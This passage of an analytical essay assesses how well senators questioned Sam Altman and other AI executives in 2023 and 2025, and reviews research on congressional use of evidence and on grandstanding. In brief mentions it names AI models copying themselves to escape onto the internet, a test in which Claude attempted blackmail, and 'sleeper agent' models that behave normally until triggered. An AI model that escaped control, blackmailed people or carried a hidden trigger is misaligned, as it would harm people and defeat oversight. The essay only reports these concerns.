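Blumenthal let Altman respond, and Altman now said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many different ways. This was a more serious admission, but he didn't describe any of those ways and Blumenthal didn't ask. If Blumenthal had left out his remark about jobs and asked, "Do you still believe that, and how would it happen?", Altman would have found it harder to talk about employment. The exchange is also a good reason to put a critic on the same panel as a chief executive.

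### A paper about public opinion

Hawley said he was trying to understand what language models could do. He cited a paper, posted about a month earlier, by Chu, Andreas, Ansolabehere and Roy, who found that a model adapted to the media a group consumes could predict the group's survey answers. Hawley asked what would happen if companies, campaigns or foreign governments used such predictions to influence voters, and ended by asking, "Should we be worried about this for our elections?"

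Hawley or his staff had clearly done some reading, but he asked only whether Altman was worried. Altman called the ability of models to manipulate and persuade one of his greatest concerns, and he supported some regulation, including rules to make clear when people are talking to an AI. Those are useful positions on the record, but the senators didn't learn whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for this ability, because Hawley didn't ask.

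Marcus added that chatbots might change people's opinions directly, and that the direction would depend on training data nobody outside OpenAI could see. Hawley could have asked Altman what was in the data, but he moved on to targeted advertising, and Altman replied that OpenAI didn't have an advertising business.

Booker later asked whether OpenAI would ever run ads, a question Altman couldn't answer by describing the company's current business. "I wouldn't say never," Altman said. In his written reply to Durbin in June, about protecting children, Altman again stated that OpenAI did not sell ads, but he did not repeat that he would not rule them out.

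### The pause letter and GPT-5

In the second round, Hawley said that about 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development". He asked whether they were right.

Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him. He said that about 27,000 people had signed and that the letter asked for a pause only on systems like GPT-5, the expected successor to GPT-4. Hawley then asked Altman whether he would pause development for six months or longer. Altman replied that OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it. He added, "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5," and said the company had no plans to do so in the next six months.

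The Judiciary Committee swears in its witnesses, so Altman said this under oath, as the forum post *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* noted. It was one of the most specific facts anyone got from him, and Hawley had not directly asked for it. Marcus's correction probably helped by moving the discussion from AI in general to one model.

OpenAI decides which model it calls GPT-5, so Altman's statement did not rule out training another large model under a different name. A staffer with technical knowledge might have passed Hawley the follow-up question "Are you training anything with more computing power than GPT-4?" Hawley did press Altman on a vaguer remark, and Altman clarified that OpenAI saw nothing dangerous enough to stop it from training its next model.

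### Licences, and Altman's pay

In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government might require licences and tests for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities". Lindsey Graham asked yes-or-no questions and learned within a few minutes whether each of the three witnesses wanted a new agency for this. Altman and Marcus did. Montgomery tried to add "some nuances", but Graham kept asking until she said she didn't think a new agency was needed. Her company, IBM, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

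John Kennedy asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". When Montgomery proposed transparency and governance, he asked what she meant by transparency, who would do the governing, and which rules she had in mind. Marcus and Altman, who answered after her, both gave numbered lists.

Altman's list was:

1. an agency that licenses work above a certain scale of capabilities and can withdraw the licence;
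2. safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet;
3. audits by independent experts.

Altman offered to give Kennedy's office a longer list of tests. Kennedy asked, "Can you send me that information?" and Altman promised he would.

Nobody had yet established which models would need a licence, so Jon Ossoff asked Altman to "take a stab" at a definition. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used to train a model, but he would prefer one based on what the model could do. Ossoff asked which capabilities he meant. When Altman offered to follow up with the office, Ossoff told him to give an opinion anyway, since he wasn't making law. Altman then named the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. Accepting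 an offer to follow up is often reasonable, but here the senators would have missed the most concrete part of the answer.

Altman told Hirono that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems, not existing models. He told Welch that the rules should put pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and leave room for small companies and open-source developers. Marcus warned that regulation could still keep small competitors out. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, doubted that a new agency would achieve much without money and scientists of its own, because the companies would "run circles around" it.

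At the end of his round, Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. "I love my current job," Altman said, and offered to recommend other people. Kennedy asked, "You make a lot of money, do you?" Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". Kennedy told Altman he needed a lawyer or an agent.

Kennedy's question about money was a proper one to ask of somebody proposing rules for his own industry, even if it sounds like a joke. It needed a follow-up, because equity would ordinarily mean a share that Altman owned in the company. Kennedy did not ask about indirect interests, such as those held through an investment fund, or about holdings in companies that did business with OpenAI.

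### The written questions

Durbin, Blumenthal, Kennedy and Thom Tillis sent Altman questions for the record. The first three also sent questions to Marcus, and Durbin and Blumenthal sent some to Montgomery. Tillis is not on the attendance list, so his questions were his only visible part in the hearing.

Altman replied five weeks later, on 22 June, in *Questions for the Record* (2023). Kennedy had followed up on the promised list by asking for the "specific list of tests that a model has to pass" before release. Altman described OpenAI's current approach instead of providing a list. The company sometimes set numerical targets and sometimes made a more "holistic" judgement about whether its understanding of the risks had become stable enough. In answer to another of Kennedy's questions, he enclosed the System Card, OpenAI's published account of how it had tested GPT-4.

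This answer was less than Altman had offered at the hearing, but it was informative. He had recommended that the government require models to pass specific tests, but OpenAI had no fixed list of its own. He also disclosed that a safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, but not models technically similar to those already released. Kennedy's written question got closer than Chris Coons had at the hearing to finding out how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Coons had called that decision the "fundamental question", but then asked about a particular training method.

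Kennedy's wording also had a weakness, because he could have been asking about either the tests OpenAI used or the tests Altman wanted the law to require. Altman answered the first question and could leave out the second.

Written questions also helped on liability, which three senators had raised in person. Altman told Durbin that he didn't yet know the right answer and would like to work together on a new framework. When Graham asked whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue, Altman said this was beyond his legal expertise. When Hawley proposed a new right to sue AI companies, Altman asked, "Can't people sue us?"

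In a written question, Durbin quoted Altman's call for "a new framework" and asked what should be in it. Altman replied that AI companies, businesses building on their models, and users should each be responsible for the choices they control. A court might consider whether the developer had reasonable safeguards and whether the user had deliberately got around them. Altman didn't say what standard of care a developer should have to meet. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) wanted companies to be responsible for harms they cause indirectly, such as when criminals use their tools to run large numbers of malicious bots.

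On copyright, Marsha Blackburn asked Altman to commit to getting artists' consent before training on their work. He talked about Jukebox, an experimental OpenAI music model, and never said yes or no. Tillis later asked in writing whether creators would get control over the use of their work. Altman described ways for them to opt out, which is much weaker protection than asking permission first. Marcus wanted companies to use copyrighted work only if its owner had opted in.

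Broad written questions worked poorly. Kennedy asked Altman what Congress should consider when regulating AI, and Durbin asked which regulations he supported. Altman gave both senators an identical five-paragraph answer. Marcus also sent both senators the same list of recommendations.

### How people judged the hearing

Remarks at the hearing and press coverage suggest that the senators were deferential. Kennedy treated Altman as a possible regulator, even though Altman's company would need a licence, then accepted his offer to suggest others. Blumenthal called the industry's willingness to take part "genuine and authentic". Courthouse News described the mood as cooperative, and TechCrunch attributed the senators' focus on Altman partly to his repeated requests for regulation. Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. The deference may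 have come more from surprise than from flattery, since senators are used to questioning executives who oppose new rules. When Altman next testified, in 2025, he warned against rules that would slow American AI, and Fortune (2025) called the lawmakers "largely friendly and deferential".

Others thought the 2023 hearing was unusually good. Booker called it one of the best he had attended in that Congress, and Welch said he had sat through all of it and enjoyed every minute. They were praising their own event, but the transcript partly supports them. The witnesses disagreed about whether to create an agency, and senators made them explain why. In CNAS (2023), a think tank's response the next day, researcher Josh Wallin said the hearing had reinforced the importance of a useful regulatory regime based on the lessons of social media.

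Both judgements are partly right. The senators got a lot of detail about the laws Altman would accept and much less about what OpenAI had found when it tested its models. Much of this difference arose because most of the senators' questions were about what Congress should do.

In *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots*, Chamber of Progress made a different complaint, that lawmakers had an early sense of AI's risks but less of its benefits. It had written to the subcommittee about those benefits.

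Another criticism was that the press had focused on the wrong hearing. The Senate's homeland security committee was holding its own hearing on AI at the same time, three floors up. Stanford Law School reproduced an article calling the homeland security hearing "arguably more important", though one of the witnesses there was a Stanford law professor. Alex Padilla, who sat on both committees, went back and forth between the hearings.

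## What influence the work has

Preparation for a hearing can succeed in four ways. The member may come away better informed, the witness may give a useful answer on the record, a company may change what it does, or Congress may change the law. One of these can happen without the others. In 2023, for example, Jon Ossoff got Sam Altman to name the abilities that should make an AI model subject to a licence, but Congress has not created a licensing system.

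The best evidence is about how congressional offices use information, and it comes from outside AI policy.

### A trial with 96 congressional offices

Crowley, Scott and colleagues ran what they believed was the first randomised trial of a way to get Congress to use more research (*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, 2021). The trial began in 2019 and covered child and family policy. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers to either a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration or a control group.

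In the programme, a policy associate met an office's staff and asked what they were working on and what evidence they needed. The team then matched the office with researchers in that field, whom it had trained in how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow. After a first meeting, the office could ask the researchers for fact sheets, briefings, testimony or comments on a draft bill. Control offices got only research material that was already public. An earlier pilot matched researchers with ten offices, which made 79 requests, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (2024).

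To measure results, the team surveyed staff at the start and about six months later on how much their offices valued research. It also searched the bills that the offices introduced in the first six months for language such as statistics, references to studies or calls for new studies. Of 405 bills on children and families, 108 contained such language.

The main result was that 23.3 percent more of the matched offices than of the control offices introduced a bill with research language. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce a child and family bill of any kind, so the programme seems to have changed what offices wrote rather than how much. Matched offices also placed 7 percent more value on research as a way of understanding issues (p = 0.04). They did not differ significantly from control offices in how much they valued research for developing policy directly or for defending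 a position they already held.

It is hard to tell how certain the 23 percent figure is. The paper's main text gives no confidence interval or p-value for it, although Crowley and Scott call the difference statistically significant in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023). It is also unclear from the wording whether 23.3 percent is a relative difference or a gap in percentage points. The paper's other percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 offices. If the two groups were equal in size, a relative difference of 23.3 percent would be a gap of about six offices, and a difference of 23.3 percentage points would be about eleven. Chance could easily produce a gap of six but would be less likely to produce one of eleven.

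The trial has other limits. The offices had all agreed to take part, and the people who designed the programme also evaluated it. They counted a bill as using research even if it only called for a study, and they did not test whether the bills were any better or became law. Crowley and Scott point to a review of behavioural health bills, in which those that cited scientific evidence were over three times more likely to pass. But sponsors who cite evidence may also be better at passing bills.

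The trial is encouraging but indirect evidence about AI hearings, because it tested neither fellows nor hearing questions. Universities have studied children and families for decades, so an office could get a useful answer from a professor. An aide preparing to question OpenAI, however, often needs facts that only OpenAI has. A fellow also spends a year in one office and takes direction from it, which might have a larger effect than a few meetings with researchers, or a smaller one if the office gives the fellow other work.

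### Emails to state legislators

The same group later tested a cheaper method, emailing research summaries to state legislators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (2023), Scott, Collier and colleagues randomly assigned three-quarters of about 4,050 legislators on health committees to receive the emails and the rest to receive none. Over about a year, the team sent up to 75 emails, each in the name of a researcher who offered to answer questions.

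Legislators who got the emails published 24 percent more social media posts that mentioned COVID-19 and contained research language (95 percent confidence interval: 4 to 48 percent). The absolute effect was small, an average of 1.59 such posts per legislator over 16 months, compared with 1.36 in the control group. They published fewer posts about producing new research than the control group did. The paper's abstract reports a 31 percent reduction, but the rate ratio of 0.31 in its results means a reduction of 69 percent.

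The team counted phrases and did not check whether the posts were accurate. Still, outside experts do something similar when they send documents to dozens of congressional aides, and the trial suggests that some of the material gets used.

Scott and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment that tested something closer to a briefing memo. Legislators who received a nonpartisan technical briefing on a bill were 60 percent more likely to support it. If members of Congress respond similarly, a memo's writer can affect a vote without arguing for either side.

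### What members use hearings for

An informed member may still have reasons not to use a hearing to gather information, and the choice of witnesses limits what anyone can learn. Ban, Park and You compiled data on 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018 for *How Are Politicians Informed?* Government officials made up about 25 percent of the witnesses, companies 9 percent, and think tanks and universities 8 percent. In a sample of House transcripts, officials and researchers used the highest proportion of words associated with analysis, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. These proportions describe how witnesses talk and don't show whether members learned anything from them.

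House committees invited relatively more officials, researchers and companies when a hearing had no bill attached, and relatively more unions, trade associations and membership groups when there was a bill. Ban and colleagues interpret this as a move from learning about a subject to finding out who supports a proposal. Party interest also affects who gets invited. When the president belonged to the other party, House committees invited fewer officials and more researchers. *How Congress Gathers Information* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) argues that legislators choose witnesses who suit their political goals.

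Ban and colleagues found that after Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the two House committees that had relied on it most invited at least 24 percent fewer witnesses from universities and think tanks. They suggest that without the office's advice, the committees were less able to identify the right scientists. Only two committees were affected in this way, and Congress cut committee staff at the same time, so the closure may not explain the whole drop. But the finding fits the case for fellows, since committees need someone who knows which experts to call.

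Members also use hearings to perform. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park (2021) studied 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016. Trained online workers compared pairs of paragraphs and picked the one that was more opinionated and less concerned with finding facts. Park used their choices to train a model, which scored about a million statements by members from 0 to 100.

The same member grandstanded more when in the minority than in the majority. The difference was 0.6 points when different parties held the House and the White House, and 1.3 points when one party held both. Both effects are modest, since members' scores have a standard deviation of 4.3. Committee chairs' statements scored more than four points lower than those of other members. Park's explanation is that members with little power to pass bills make speeches instead. Her definition of grandstanding includes questions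 meant to embarrass a witness, so a hostile question could get a high score even if it produces a valuable admission.

Voters may reward grandstanding. An early version of Park's *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (2023), quoted in Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021), reported that members' vote share tends to rise when they grandstand more than in the previous Congress. An aide who writes careful factual questions may therefore be asking the member to give up votes.

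*Scientists in Congress* (Ban, Park and You, 2026), which uses hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018, found that members of both parties grandstanded more when they questioned researchers, especially those from think tanks. Republicans did so more than Democrats. *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) found more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in those about solutions or how policy is implemented. Staff who draft the first memo to the chair could therefore propose a hearing on what a safety test should include, which will probably produce better questions than one on whether AI is dangerous.

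### Altman's second Senate hearing

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee alongside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data centre company CoreWeave. All four witnesses represented companies, so nobody played the role Gary Marcus had in 2023.

According to the official record of the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Ted Cruz, the chair, asked Sam Altman how harmful it would be for America to create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. Two years earlier, he had recommended creating an agency to license powerful models and requiring models to pass tests before release. Cruz opposed such rules and had little reason to bring up Altman's earlier recommendations.

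Brian Schatz, who spoke next, asked whether Altman was saying that self-regulation was sufficient. Altman said no. He thought some policy was good, but he had become more afraid that it could go too far "as I have learned more about how the world works." With one short question, Schatz got a clear position from Altman and part of an explanation for the change. But Schatz also said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval, and he then asked Microsoft about labels for AI-generated content.

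Neither senator quoted the 2023 testimony in his exchange with Altman, nor did Amy Klobuchar, who had questioned him at the earlier hearing. A prepared follow-up could have been, "In 2023 you wanted models to pass safety tests before release. Do you still?" Altman might have answered that he had meant only much more powerful systems. A senator could then have asked whether OpenAI had built one yet.

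A different committee with different staff held the 2023 hearing, which may be why the earlier testimony didn't come up in these exchanges. Nine senators later sent Altman written questions, including Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn, who had also questioned him in 2023.

Klobuchar asked a good technical question about which standards or metrics OpenAI used to check its training data and the accuracy of its models' answers. Altman said that errors had become much less common and that ChatGPT now cited sources, but he named no metric. Klobuchar said she would be watching the issue and moved on. John Hickenlooper had more success when he asked Brad Smith of Microsoft how the company evaluated its Copilot assistant before release. Smith described a board on which Microsoft and OpenAI jointly decide whether a model is safe to deploy, and a second board within Microsoft. Staff could follow up by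 asking for the boards' decisions on a particular model.

### A better-informed House hearing

In June 2025 the House select committee on China questioned Jack Clark of Anthropic and two other witnesses. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praised several of the committee's questions. He had found a Senate hearing the month before "highly painful". He also quoted Peter Wildeford, another commentator, who called the House hearing the most serious discussion Congress had ever held about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

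Some of the questions did show that somebody had read the technical work and turned it into something a member could ask aloud. Neal Dunn asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had attempted blackmail, and about research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something activates them. Clark said testing could help. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better, but thank you for your answer." Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that might soon carry out their own research and development.

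Other parts were weaker. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the ranking member, played a clip that he said was from *The Matrix*, but Mowshowitz says it wasn't. Seth Moulton asked what an international agreement on AI should include, but time ran out before the witness could explain what he wanted on superintelligence. Jill Tokuda asked about two other subjects before superintelligence, which left no time for an answer. Asking the most important question first would have been an easy improvement.

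Mowshowitz also complained that Clark held back what Anthropic knew about the dangers. Both commentators want Congress to take extreme risks from AI more seriously, and they judged the hearing largely by that standard. Someone more concerned with biased hiring software might have been less impressed. Neither commentator says who prepared the members, so their praise doesn't show that fellows or outside experts improved the hearing.

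### Whether companies change what they do

There is little evidence of this effect. Executives make promises at hearings, but many of these promises are too vague to check, and others describe what the company already intended to do. In May 2025 Bernie Moreno asked Altman to have his staff work with Moreno's office on protecting children. Altman said OpenAI would be "delighted". The promise had no deadline and wasn't tied to a product, so it would be difficult to say whether OpenAI had broken it.

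At the same hearing, Altman told Ted Budd that OpenAI would release an open model that summer, one that other developers could download and build on. OpenAI released it in August, but it had announced the plan in March, before the hearing, so Budd's question did not cause the release.

To credit a hearing with a change, an observer would need to know what the company was doing before, what it did afterwards, and what else was pushing it to change, such as lawsuits, customers or competitors. Staff can make the company's conduct before and after easier to establish by asking for a dated document at the hearing and an update six months later. They also need the witness to attend, and Altman declined to appear before Josh Hawley's subcommittee in September 2026.

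### What happened to licensing

The proposal to license AI companies is the best case for tracing testimony into legislation. In September 2023, four months after Altman's first hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Hawley published their Bipartisan Framework for a U.S. AI Act. It would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body and obtain licences. Altman had recommended something similar to the same two senators, which suggests but doesn't prove that the hearing produced the framework.

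It may well have helped, but the senators had other sources. Marcus had also supported an agency. Jeff Alstott of RAND had circulated his licensing proposal among congressional staff before Altman testified. By October Blumenthal's office also had a Horizon fellow who had worked at OpenAI, though nobody has shown that the fellow worked on the plan.

The framework also differs from what Altman wanted. It gave GPT-4 as an example of a model it would cover, while Altman had told senators that licensing was for much more powerful future systems. It would have let people sue AI companies over certain harms, a proposal Hawley, not Altman, had made at the hearing. At least part of the framework therefore looks like the senators' own work.

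Congress did not pass the framework. One explanation is that the politics changed. By May 2025 Cruz was praising President Trump for reversing his predecessor's AI policy, and he compared licensing-style rules to European regulation, which he blamed for driving away investment. Companies' views had shifted too, as Altman's testimony showed. But the framework had already failed to advance while Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House. Almost any AI bill was hard to pass, however good the hearings behind it. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's ranking member, said at the 2025 hearing that seven narrower bills had cleared the committee the year before and then stalled.

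The Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes, did pass both chambers in 2025. It addressed a specific harm with identifiable victims and, as Klobuchar noted, had the First Lady's support, while licensing had neither advantage. Blumenthal and Hawley returned to the subject in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. The idea outlasted their first framework, perhaps more because of the two sponsors' continued interest than because of any one hearing.

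### What "helped organise" can show

TechCongress says its fellows helped organise the 2023 Altman hearing. If so, they did some of the work, but the hearing might have happened and gone just as well without them, since the subcommittee had its own counsels and Altman was already meeting senators. A claim to have "contributed to" a law is even weaker evidence of influence, because dozens of aides, lobbyists and experts can truthfully say the same.

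Simply comparing offices with and without fellows would not show whether fellows improve hearing questions. Fellows and offices choose each other, so an office that takes a technologist probably already cared about technology and might have asked better questions anyway.

The Crowley trial shows that a fairer test is possible. If more offices wanted fellows than a programme could supply, the programme could choose among suitable offices by lot, then compare hearing questions from offices with and without fellows over the following year. Reviewers who didn't know which offices had fellows could judge whether members asked for specific facts and followed up on evasive answers. With about 15 TechCongress fellows a year, the test would need several years to produce a clear result. Some offices and fellows would also miss out on the match they preferred.

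An easier method would be to save the drafts. With the office's permission, a fellow could keep the first version of a question, the version in the briefing book and a record of what the member actually said, then release them after the member left office. That would show who wrote what, but not what another aide would have written instead.

Both the programmes and their critics need this evidence. Critics cannot prove that a donor shaped the licensing framework by pointing to a fellow in Blumenthal's office, nor can TechCongress prove that its fellows improved the hearing by saying so on its website.
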